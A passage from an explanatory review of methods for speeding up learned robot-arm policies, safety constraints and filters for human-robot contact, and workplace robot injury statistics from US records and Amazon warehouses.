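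That reason no longer applies if the plant measures only cycle time, or if someone else has to spend time dealing with the failures. At double speed, the learned policy would fail about 166 times an hour. A crooked parcel harms nobody, but if a person had to reach into the cell after each failure, they would be exposed to the robot far more often.

The calculation depends on the success rates, and the 100% came from the best of three ACT policies. The researchers trained all three on the same data, varying only the random numbers that training started from. At normal speed the policies succeeded in 100, 70 and 62 of 100 trials, and at double speed in 53, 36 and 14. Even the best policy's true success rate at normal speed could be as low as 96%. If each failure took a minute, that rate would reduce throughput from 255 parcels an hour to 209.

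More demonstrations improved success at normal speed but hardly at all at double speed. With 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations, the best policy succeeded 27%, 44% and 100% of the time at normal speed, and 46%, 44% and 53% of the time at double speed. Testing the policy trained on 297 demonstrations only at normal speed would miss its 47% failure rate at double speed.

Other learned policies may respond differently. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise, went from 68% at normal speed to 73% at an intermediate speed and 54% at double speed. Its drop from normal to double speed was slightly smaller than the expert's. These results all come from one simulated task with constant friction and perfect measurements. They show that a learned policy can be much more sensitive to speed than its expert, but not how common this is.

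In a real factory, a policy's failures at normal speed may be a bigger problem than its speed, as the disappointing results of the Siemens packing trial suggest. Suppose a policy with ParcelStow's cycle time succeeds 70% of the time and each failure takes a minute to clear, so it produces 79 good parcels an hour. Shortening the cycle to 10.2 s without losing reliability would raise that to 89, while halving the failures at the original speed would raise it to 132.

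### Speeding up the easy parts

Several groups have tried to run policies faster without failing as many tasks. SAIL, a system built by Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, addresses each cause of failure separately. They train the policy on the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations instead of those the operator commanded, and use a stiffer, high-gain controller to move the arm through the positions the policy outputs. The policy continues its previous list of positions while the arm is on track, but plans afresh if the tracking error grows too large. The robot keeps following the old list while the computer works out the next one. It also slows down wherever the demonstrated movement was complicated or the gripper is about to open or close.

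In a simulated task with a can, the original policy succeeded 97% of the time and took 5.5 s. Simply running it faster cut the time to 2.3 s but lowered success to 87%, while SAIL took 1.8 s and succeeded 92% of the time. On a high-precision task, running the policy faster reduced success from 83% to 55%. SAIL kept success at 86%, mainly by limiting the speed to about 1.2 times that of the demonstrations.

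The group also tested seven tasks on real arms, with ten runs of each. SAIL completed 48 of the 70 runs at 1.8 to 3.3 times the speed of the demonstrations, while the policy they had simply sped up completed 34. SAIL succeeded in 90% of runs at packing chicken, but only 40% at stacking cups and 30% at folding cloth. The comparison did not include the policy at normal speed, so it doesn't show how many of SAIL's 22 failures came from the extra speed. At wiping a board, SAIL succeeded in 70% of runs and the simpler method in 90%. The researchers suspect that SAIL's stiff controller could not adapt to constant contact.

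SpeedTuning leaves the original policy alone and trains a second one, by reinforcement learning, to choose how fast to run it. At each step the second policy receives

α × v² + 1 if the task is complete

where v is the speed multiplier and α sets how much speed is worth. Doubling the speed quadruples the reward per step. The episode then takes about half as many steps, so if it ends when the task does, the total reward for speed doubles. With v instead of v², the total would hardly change, which may be why Yuan and colleagues got less acceleration that way. They also found that making the reward for speed too steep lowered the success rate.

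SpeedTuning ran the robot more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy across three simulated and three real tasks. When pouring almonds, the robot moved quickly while opening the lid and picking up the can, slowed down to pour, and finished in 200 time steps instead of 500. The researchers show success rates only in graphs and describe them as adequate. On the real robots, they stopped training before the policy had fully converged, which they say may explain a slightly lower success rate.

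Both methods run the arm fastest through free space, where speed rarely spoils the task but a person might be standing. SAIL slows down for complicated movements and when the gripper is about to close, but not for a person in the way. SpeedTuning's cameras might show the person, but its reward doesn't encourage slowing down unless the person's presence makes the task fail.

A separate safety system would have to slow the robot instead, which could cancel the gain. With the illustrative arm from the separation calculation, an operator at a bench 1.2 m away would not trigger a stop at 0.5 m/s, but at 1.0 m/s the arm would stay stopped for as long as the operator was there. If the operator is there half the time, doubling the arm's speed gains nothing. Speedups measured in a laboratory where nobody walks past are therefore an upper limit for a shared cell.

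### Learning what happens at high speed

SAIL and SpeedTuning change only the pace of a robot's movements, which is not enough when an object reacts differently to a fast push. Cho, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Play Contouring Control*, therefore collect two kinds of data. Slow demonstrations show how the task should progress. In what the researchers call play, the robot moves objects around quickly without having to complete a task, and a neural network learns from this to predict the results of fast actions.

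While the robot works, software tests many possible action sequences on the network. It scores each sequence higher for progress along the demonstrated course of the task and lower for straying from that course or making large movements. The robot carries out the beginning of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. This lets it push more gently or from a different angle, which it could not do by changing pace alone.

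The researchers tested this in 50 trials on each of three simulated tasks. Two of the tasks involved pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In the slippery version, a block moving at 0.1 m/s when contact ends slides another 9.5 cm.

| | Original policy | SAIL | Expert-Play Contouring Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 88%, 24.3 s | 66%, 19.8 s | 90%, 12.2 s |
| Picking and placing a cube | 96%, 6.8 s | 96%, 3.8 s | 96%, 3.3 s |
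| Pushing a slippery block | 68%, 28.8 s | 46%, 18.5 s | 74%, 17.7 s |

Times are medians for successful trials. On the group's own measure of throughput, which rewards quick successes and subtracts for failures, the new method averaged twice the original policy's score. Two of the new method's developers had also worked on SAIL, so they probably ran the comparison competently. Another method, which adjusts only the pace but predicts the effect on the robot's own motion, did slightly better on the first two tasks and much worse on the slippery one.

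The evidence from a real robot is weak, because the researchers describe only one pair of runs. The arm pushed a block into place in 13 s with their method and 22 s with the imitation policy. For this they had collected 2.7 hours of play, in which the robot pushes things around without trying to finish a task, at 2.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. A factory would have to collect such data behind a fence, because a robot moving this way could injure people nearby.

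*Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* (Yamane, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce fast demonstrations instead of speeding up a finished policy. A person demonstrates the task slowly on a UR5e arm. The arm replays the recording at twice the speed, and software measures how far it strayed from the original path and shifts the commands to correct for 40% of the error. If the arm ended up 10 mm short, the software moves the commanded position 4 mm further for the next attempt. After three attempts, the software raises the speed to three times the original, starting from the corrected commands, and it continues this way up to ten times.

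The researchers then trained ACT on the fast recordings. It put a peg into a hole in all 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions, at about ten times the speed of the original recording. The hole had 2 mm of tolerance, so the fit was easier than many in industry. On a whiteboard task at six times the original speed, the policy erased only about 65% of the line on average.

This group also found that the average contact force (root mean square) stayed between 5.5 and 6.0 N as the replayed recordings went from four to ten times the original speed. When the researchers instead corrected the recording at each speed without building up gradually, the force reached 6.9 N. Policies trained on the gradual recordings also pressed slightly less hard, at 6.1 to 7.2 N compared with 6.7 to 7.5 N. So a tenfold increase in speed doesn't have to make the arm press much harder on the workpiece,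 provided the path is accurate and the arm yields on contact.

These averages cannot show that the arm is safe to touch, because they can hide a short, severe blow. The arm had also learned from its demonstrations where the hole was, and slowed down or yielded accordingly, but a person's hand would be somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover.

The robot's protective stop activated in some of these trials. One of the recordings that the researchers corrected without a gradual build-up triggered it on the 22nd attempt at ten times the speed. When they used a stiff, high-gain controller like the one SAIL relies on, the robot stopped as soon as it touched anything. A plant that wanted the accuracy of a stiff controller might be tempted to raise the force needed to trigger the stop, which would help the robot finish its task but give less protection to anyone it hit.

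### π∗0.6 and practice on the job

The best evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and reliability comes from π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Its developers first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it practise individual tasks on real robots. Amin and colleagues used a time-based reward in which every step scores −1 except the last, which scores 0 if the robot succeeded and −C if it failed, where C is a large number. The reward has no term for force or for distance from people. A run that bumped somebody's arm would score the same as one that touched nobody if both were labelled successes and took the same number of steps. People assign the success label and could mark such a run a failure, but the criteria the developers describe are about folded shirts, assembled boxes and spilled coffee.

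A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Software uses its predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold, and the policy trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot is working, the developers always prompt the policy for better actions. Human experts also take over during some practice runs, and the developers label all their corrections as better. The policy therefore learns from situations it got into itself, at its own speed, which are missing from training that uses only slow demonstrations.

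After practice, the model's throughput more than doubled in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate roughly halved. To practice folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster, for a total gain in throughput of about 50%. Assembling factory packaging boxes took more practice. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second, when the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit.

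Some of the improvement in reliability follows directly from the speed. The developers count a box as a failure if it takes longer than 600 s, and most box assembly failures were timeouts, so a faster robot passes more of these tests even if it makes just as many mistakes. Speed can't explain all of the improvement, though. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier version had often got wrong, and succeeded 97% of the time.

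These results show that training can make a robot both faster and more reliable at its task, at least when it starts out slow and error-prone. They don't show how training affects injuries, because the developers report neither contact forces nor distances from people. A lower failure rate should mean that people step in less often, but a faster robot makes more attempts, which can offset much of the reduction. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts an hour and fails at four. If its throughput doubles from 16 to 32 good items an hour and its failure rate halves to 10%, it makes about 36 attempts an hour and fails at about 3.6 of them. A person who clears each failure would approach the robot almost as often as before.

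## Experiments on training robots under safety constraints

The speedup experiments recorded whether the robot finished its job. Other researchers have trained robot arms to stay under a contact force limit or keep a minimum distance from a person, and counted how often the arms failed to do so. Some penalized violations in the reward, some trained the policy under an explicit safety constraint, and some added a safety filter outside the policy. Filters came closest to eliminating violations, usually with little loss in task success. But these experiments mostly used recordings or simulated hands to represent people.

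### A penalty on contact force

Mulkana and colleagues used ContactRL to train a small robot arm, a UR3e, to take objects such as screws from a person's open palm. The robot can hardly do this without touching the hand, so the researchers set a force limit of 50 N, above which they expect discomfort. In their simulation, the hand is a flat 0.5 kg plate placed in a new position for each run.

The arm loses points in proportion to its distance from the hand and gains 500 for reaching the object. Smaller terms discourage jerky movement and encourage large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. The last term depends on the contact force F. The paper gives separate formulas for forces below and above the limit, but both simplify to

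weight × (50 − F)

The penalty therefore rises at the same rate above and below the 50 N limit. With the final weight of 2, each extra newton removes two points. Ignoring the smaller terms, a 10 N touch earns 580 points and a 100 N blow still earns 400, which is far better than missing the object. Lowering the limit to 40 N would take 20 points off every contact, so it would not strengthen the incentive for gentle contact. The weight determines how much force matters in training, and the limit is mainly used to count violations afterwards.

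The researchers compared five sets of weights in simulation. With no force term, the arm exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. A force term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without changing the completion time, so most of the hard contacts had not saved time. Doubling the weight made the arm too cautious. Adding terms for smoothness and step size to the doubled force term reduced violations to 0.2%, and the arm completed the task faster than the other safe versions. Part of the improvement therefore came from rewarding a sensible approach to the hand, which a higher force penalty alone did not produce.

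The researchers also compared ContactRL with two constrained methods over 1,000 simulated runs. Constrained Policy Optimization searches for small policy updates that keep the average cost within its threshold. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of the cost penalty during training.

| Method | Success | Average time | Average force | Runs above 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N | 0.2% |
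| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N | 2.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 56% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N | 0.2% |

The violation rates are rough. The paper also reports one violation for ContactRL and seven for Constrained Policy Optimization, which would be 0.1% and 0.7% of 1,000 runs. The comparison is probably also biased towards ContactRL, since the researchers tried five versions of its reward and describe no similar tuning for the other methods. Still, a simple penalty did at least as well in this experiment as methods designed to enforce a limit.

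Even 0.2% would be a lot in production, because at the milling cell's pace of 120 handovers an hour, the robot would exceed the limit about once every four hours. The researchers acknowledge that the policy alone cannot guarantee safety, and for the physical tests they added the kinetic-energy filter, which caps the arm's speed.

Twelve people each held out five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The peak force stayed below 7 N in 95% of them and below 10 N in all. With this many trials, the true rate of forces above 10 N could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence. The filter ran in every trial, so the results do not show how much training contributed to the low forces. The researchers report no completion times for the physical handovers.

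The real arm was also inaccurate. In 30 separate reaching trials, it ended within 1 cm of its target only half the time. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between the simulation and the real arm, and partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target. During the handovers, some participants moved their hands to help the robot complete the pickup, even though they had instructions to be cautious. A worker behind on a quota would probably make the same adjustment faster and with less care.

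### Filters that stop the arm in time

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated six-joint arm at a table where a simulated person was working. The person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of somebody walking up to the table and using a wrench, and the researchers varied the recording's position and starting time. The reward encouraged the arm to finish its task as quickly as possible.

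The policy chose a new intermediate position five times a second. The filter, which worked much like the verified motion in the jigsaw experiment, checked 250 times a second that the arm could still stop in time.

With random goals, the unfiltered arm collided with the person in about 20% of runs, while the filtered arm had no dangerous collisions. Both arms reached the goal in about 65% of runs. In about 10% of runs, the recorded person walked into the filtered arm after it had stopped, which the researchers count as safe. Most other failures happened because the person blocked the way.

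In a second experiment, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The unfiltered arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs after that, and it never learned to reach the goal reliably. Each collision ended the run, so the arm had less chance to explore the space beyond the person. The filtered arm learned to go around the person, so the filter improved both safety and task success, although the researchers do not report how long successful runs took.

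They also tried a large penalty for collisions on the unfiltered arm, and it did not help. ContactRL's penalty may have worked better because it is graded. An arm that presses slightly less hard earns slightly more reward, while a collision penalty of this kind is all or nothing.

Training lasted 6,000 runs, so a 20% collision rate means about 1,200 collisions with the simulated person. A plant that continued training a robot on its own production line would need the filter active from the first run.

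### Reducing the number of interventions

A filter that keeps stopping the arm wastes time. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) therefore looked for ways to make the filter intervene less often, first by deducting points for each intervention. They tested this in a simple simulation where a small robot drives to buttons and avoids moving obstacles. Deducting 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. When they deducted 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its task performance dropped drastically. Any useful deduction has to lie between these two values, and raising the reward for finishing the task would probably shift this range.

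They then trained an arm to reach past a recorded person. With the filter alone, the arm triggered a stop in 2.5% of steps. The researchers added a check before each action. If the action might trigger a stop, one version of the check replaced it with a random action that would not, and the other replaced it with a safe action near the original. Both versions reduced stops to about 0.25% of steps. The random replacements did not reduce performance, and the nearby ones reduced it only a little.

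The researchers also trained a policy with a Lagrangian method to keep interventions below a threshold. Even after extensive tuning, the policy could not both perform the reaching task well and reduce interventions. In the button task, the same method greatly reduced wrong button presses. The researchers conclude that constrained training suits limits that are not critical to safety and are hard to enforce with a filter.

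### What a filter costs when it permits contact

The group's later framework also lets the arm touch people if its kinetic energy is low enough. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) distinguish contacts that could trap part of the body from those in which the person can move away. For an edged tool, they limit this energy to 0.02 J for a trapped hand and 0.375 J for a free one. The arm may therefore move more than four times as fast when the hand is free.

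They recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stopped robot. They then simulated the robot's arm moving among the recorded people and measured how much of its path it completed under each method, compared with an arm that ignored people.

| Method, with a blunt tool | Share of the unrestricted arm's progress |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
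| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as a possible trap | 82.3% |
| Limit energy, distinguishing the two kinds of contact | 92.6% |

At these rates, a movement that takes 10 s without restrictions would take about 17 s if the arm stopped at the last safe moment, and 10.8 s under the full energy method. With a real arm and a person working beside it, the two methods achieved 56% and 94% of the unrestricted progress. This is much better for productivity than fixed zones, but the arm followed a preset path. A learned policy might lose less progress by planning around the filter, or lose more if it kept heading for places where people were working.

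The researchers also measured trapping impacts with four tool shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so the tests show that the arm limited its energy correctly but not how well the sensors find people.

These settings also depend on the tool. When a tool traps a hand, the framework permits 0.49 J if the tool is blunt and 0.02 J if it has an edge. If maintenance staff fit an edged gripper without updating the setting, the arm may trap a hand at about five times the permitted speed. ContactRL's budget of 0.30 J would be acceptable for a blunt gripper but is 15 times the limit for an edged gripper that traps a hand.

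### Constraints on vision-language-action models

Researchers have begun to apply the same designs to vision-language-action models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a constrained training method with a separate threshold for each kind of safety cost. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that such Lagrangian training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. Training focuses only on the task when the robot can stay safe, and on recovery when it is near an unsafe state.

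The paper reports 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. These results suggest that SafeVLA was far from the best available compromise, but they don't rule out a trade-off between safety and success. A vision-language model produces the safety scores used in training by judging images against a rubric. If it misses a hand in an image, the second network learns from an incorrect score.

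*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses safety violations during training by moving the trial and error into a learned video model, which predicts the camera images and collision risk that would follow an action. The robot doesn't have to hit anything real to learn, but the quality of the training depends on how accurate these predictions are.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead added a filter to an existing model without retraining it. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle in the camera image, other software locates it and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper outside the ellipsoid. In simulations with household objects as obstacles, the filter improved the collision avoidance rate by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

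The proof behind this filter covers only the gripper and one correctly identified obstacle. With two people at the bench, the filter might protect only one of them, and the arm's elbow could hit either. To remove noise, the software also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre. This hardly matters for a milk carton, but the discarded points could include a person's outstretched hand.

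### Benchmarks without people

Much of the work on vision-language-action models measures safety by what happens to objects. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes furniture with more than 200 N, moves a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, or tilts something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require it.

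Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. Success rates also did not reliably show which models were safer. One model succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than another on the tabletop tasks but had a smaller share of safe runs, 72.0% compared with 77.4%. Further training on the benchmark's safety labels raised one model's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

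The scenes contain no people, so these results don't measure injury rates. Fan and colleagues take the 200 N limit from the ISO specification for contact with people and apply it to furniture and other contacts as a stand-in. A robot that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm fails the same yes-or-no check as one that slams into a cupboard, though the benchmark also scores severity. A policy could improve its safety score by learning not to disturb bottles without learning anything about avoiding human hands.

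The benchmarks that include people usually replay recordings of them. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) offers eight simulated tasks with recorded people and a built-in safety filter. If the robot is late, the recorded person makes small idle movements until it catches up, but cannot respond by reaching around it. Policies trained on seven recordings of a lifting task did almost as well on two new ones, so they had not simply memorised the movements. But none of the learning methods tested could reliably take an object from a person or stack blocks together with a person. ContactRL's higher success at handovers may be partly due to its much simpler simulated hand.

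Someone who has noticed that the robot always stops, and reaches past it to save time, may move in ways that the training data does not include. A penalty or an average limit does not protect against such movements, because the policy learns only from the behaviour in that data. The problem matters less for a filter that allows for any human movement up to a maximum speed.

### Feedback from people

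Measurements of force and distance don't show whether people feel safe, so some researchers train robots on people's judgements instead. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 such studies across factories, care and disaster response. Only one study measured perceived safety, and many had fewer than 25 participants.

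They then ran an experiment in virtual reality. While 44 people sorted crates, a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth, stopping whenever it came within 1 m of a person or another robot. The participants judged whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could give feedback whenever they liked, while the system asked the other group for it after every third delivery.

People in the prompted group gave about nine answers each, compared with five in the other group, and 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78%. But the unprompted answers were much closer to how safe people later said they had felt. There was also weak evidence that the unprompted answers better reflected how dangerously the robot had approached. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompts came at a bad time, just after the robot had completed a task.

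Nobody trained a robot on these answers. A reward based on the prompted answers would have favored the robot's existing distances almost every time, even for people who felt unsafe. Voluntary feedback seems more useful, but people have to take the time to give it. The researchers excluded four more participants who gave no feedback. On a busy production line, a worker's silence could mean that the robot is staying far enough away or that the worker has no time to complain.

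### The missing test of production pressure

None of these experiments deliberately made output more valuable while keeping the safety limit fixed. The closest ones varied the penalty. In the simple speed model, halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the value of output. ContactRL's 52% violation rate without a force term therefore gives some idea of how strong production pressure could affect a policy restrained only by a penalty. There is no comparable measurement for constrained training or filters.

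A direct test would train the same arm with a filter and with a Lagrangian method, repeating the training with larger deductions for each step. With a working filter, collisions should stay at zero however large the deduction, so as well as recording violations, the researchers would need to count the filter's interventions and measure how close to the limit the arm runs. With a Lagrangian method, they could track whether the multiplier rises. The results would show how much pressure each design can withstand before people have a strong reason to loosen the limit.

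## Injury statistics on robots and the pace of work

Robot injuries are too rare to measure in a few hours of laboratory work, but official records cover whole countries over decades. These records mostly concern conventional robots. Separate evidence from Amazon's warehouses concerns people who have to keep pace with robots.

### Finding robots in the records

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Officials code each death by the type of machine involved, but from 1992 to 2017 they had no separate code for robots. For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read every match. He counted a death if a robot contributed to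 it, for example by knocking someone into another machine. He excluded it if the description mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job.

One keyword search found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. The true number is probably higher, because the search did not include words such as "manipulator" and some descriptions of the deaths gave little detail.

Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Like the crooked casting in the milling cell, such jobs often hold up production until somebody finishes them. Hurry could have contributed to many of these deaths, but the census does not record whether workers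 were hurrying.

The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. The share that name the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%, so officials were probably just writing more down, and maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

The number of deaths hardly changed, staying between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period. Over roughly the same years, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, although with so few deaths, a sizeable change in either direction could go undetected.

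*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines nonfatal injuries using the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, which cover amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

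The reports come from only 32 of 54 US states and territories because the other 22 run their own safety programmes (*Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*). Michigan, one of those 22, had six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, as many as any other state.

Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. The finger amputations support this, because a scanner that reliably detects a walking person may still miss a hand reaching past a guard.

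The largest collection of robot injury data comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of the state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Their keywords matched 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read each claim's description, usually one to three sentences long, and rated how certain they were that a robot was involved. They discussed the doubtful cases and kept 1,076 claims.

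| Source | What counts as a case | Years | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Death anywhere in the US | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Amputation, lost eye or hospital admission in 32 US jurisdictions | 2015–2022 | 77 | 10 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claim in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 54 |

Ohio's figure is five times the total for 32 jurisdictions because its insurer counts much milder injuries. International comparisons have the same problem. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, and cites a finding that the country has more than twice as many a year as OECD countries do. The comparison reveals little about which factories are safer without a common threshold for an injury and the number of robots in each country.

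Keyword searches are also slow, and researchers can easily miss cases. Investigators in Washington State also use keyword searches to find robot injuries, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says a standard classification would help them identify and monitor cases.

### The Ohio claims

In 85% of the Ohio claims, the worker missed no more than seven days. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million cost, and six people with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the total cost.

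Many of these injuries did not involve a robot hitting anyone. Contact with objects or equipment, which includes people bumping into a machine, caused 58% of the claims. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for a robot, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. An employer with a perfect collision-avoidance system could therefore still have many robot-related claims.

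Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh's group suggests that new safety standards and better technology contributed. That is plausible, but the researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Ohio lost many manufacturing jobs over the same period, and the pandemic closed factories for part of 2020. Very large employers also tend to insure themselves, so their workers' injuries are missing from these records.

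Claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%, compared with 48% for milder ones. This makes it more likely that injuries really fell, because serious injuries are harder to leave unreported. But it does not show that robot standards caused the drop. Comparing robot claims with claims from other machinery in the same factories would be a better test.

The study's figure for collaborative robots is its most misleading number. According to the abstract, 75.7% of claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. A reader could easily conclude that robots built to work beside people cause three-quarters of robot injuries.

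The reviewers classified each claim as collaborative, autonomous/automatic, or undetermined. They counted a claim as collaborative if it involved work such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding. Conventional robots in cages do all of these jobs too. Welders also filed more claims than workers in any other occupation, and robot welding was common long before collaborative arms.

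The dates make the figure even less plausible. Arms designed to work beside people were rare in factories before about 2010, and more than half of the claims probably came from the first ten years, because the number of claims was falling. The reviewers could also confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims. Even if all 336 were among the 815 they classed as collaborative, the other 479 involved a caged robot or one whose guarding was unclear.

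The 75.7% figure therefore seems to describe people working with or around robots in general. It is not evidence that collaborative arms are more dangerous than caged ones, or that power and force limiting has failed.

### Whether more robots mean fewer injuries

Counts of robot injuries leave out the injuries that robots prevent. A welding robot might hurt one technician in 20 years and spare several welders burns and bad backs. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimates the net effect in the United States from 2005 to 2011.

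Their injury rates came from an OSHA survey of about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries. The researchers did not know which of these had robots, so they estimated the exposure of each local labour market:

exposure = sum over all industries of (local share of jobs in 1990 × US robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose a fifth of a town's workers made cars in 1990 and the rest worked in industries without robots. If car makers nationwide go from 50 to 80 robots per 1,000 workers, the town's exposure rises from 10 to 16, even if its own car plant hasn't bought any robots.

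Other factors, such as a surge in orders, could affect both robot purchases and injuries in an area. To reduce this problem, the researchers used only the part of each area's robot exposure that they could predict from robot adoption in nine European countries and from local employment in 1970. They also compared each area with itself over time and removed year-to-year changes common to all areas.

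The results below are for an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Injuries leading to days off, restricted work or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.15 | +0.13, not statistically significant |

An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers is estimated to reduce total injuries by 16%, and injuries in manufacturing by 28%. The actual increase over the period was much smaller, at 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers. By the same estimate, it prevented 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, or about 5% of the average injury rate.

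Gihleb and colleagues apply this reduction to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011 and estimate about 509,000 fewer injuries. That figure is hard to accept because they found a significant effect only in manufacturing, which employed about 12 million people. Applying the manufacturing estimate to those workers alone would give a reduction of less than 60,000 injuries.

Injuries that kept people off work did not fall measurably. Given the reported standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a 6% decrease to an 18% increase. The benefit seems to come from a drop in milder injuries, perhaps because robots took over heavy and repetitive jobs. The researchers found that people in areas with more robots became less likely to work in physically demanding occupations. They also cite a warning that the data on days off are less reliable than the other two measures, so the lack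 of a measurable fall might partly reflect poor reporting.

The study has some good checks. From 1996 to 2001, injury rates were not falling faster in the areas that later gained the most robots, and the results held up when the researchers allowed for different trends in each state. However, the study period includes the financial crisis, when car makers, which use many robots, cut production sharply. If slower lines meant fewer injuries, some of the effect attributed to robots could be due to the slower pace. Using European data does not solve this, because areas with many car workers still have the highest measured exposure to robots.

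The study is reasonable evidence that industrial robots reduced injuries in US manufacturing. It cannot show whether a particular plant became safer, or what happened to people who had to work faster to keep a robot supplied.

### Faster work in Amazon's warehouses

The best-known evidence on this comes from Amazon's warehouses, where the injuries come mainly from lifting, reaching and repeating the same movement. At traditional sites, workers walk to the shelves. At robotic sites, robots bring shelving units called pods to the workers, according to the National Safety Council. A worker storing goods takes an item from a box, scans it and puts it on a shelf in a pod about two metres high.

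Reveal, a US investigative newsroom, reported that Amazon expected workers at traditional warehouses to pick and scan about 100 items an hour, and those at robotic ones as many as 400. At the higher rate, a worker handles an item every 9 seconds instead of every 36. Much of the 36 seconds may have gone on walking, so the worker isn't necessarily moving four times as fast, but could be using their back and shoulders to lift and reach four times as often.

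Carrier Management (2020) reported these figures and quoted Kathleen Fagan, an OSHA medical officer, who told Reveal that injuries increase when robots move products faster and workers have to lift them faster. OSHA had warned Amazon in 2015 about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, examined whether robots made warehouse jobs safer. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, they compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses, using 2016 to 2020 data from more than 140 sites. They expected two opposing effects. Robots would take over some of the riskiest tasks, but the work left for people would be less varied and faster.

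Sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The researchers attribute the increase at least partly to the faster pace of work.

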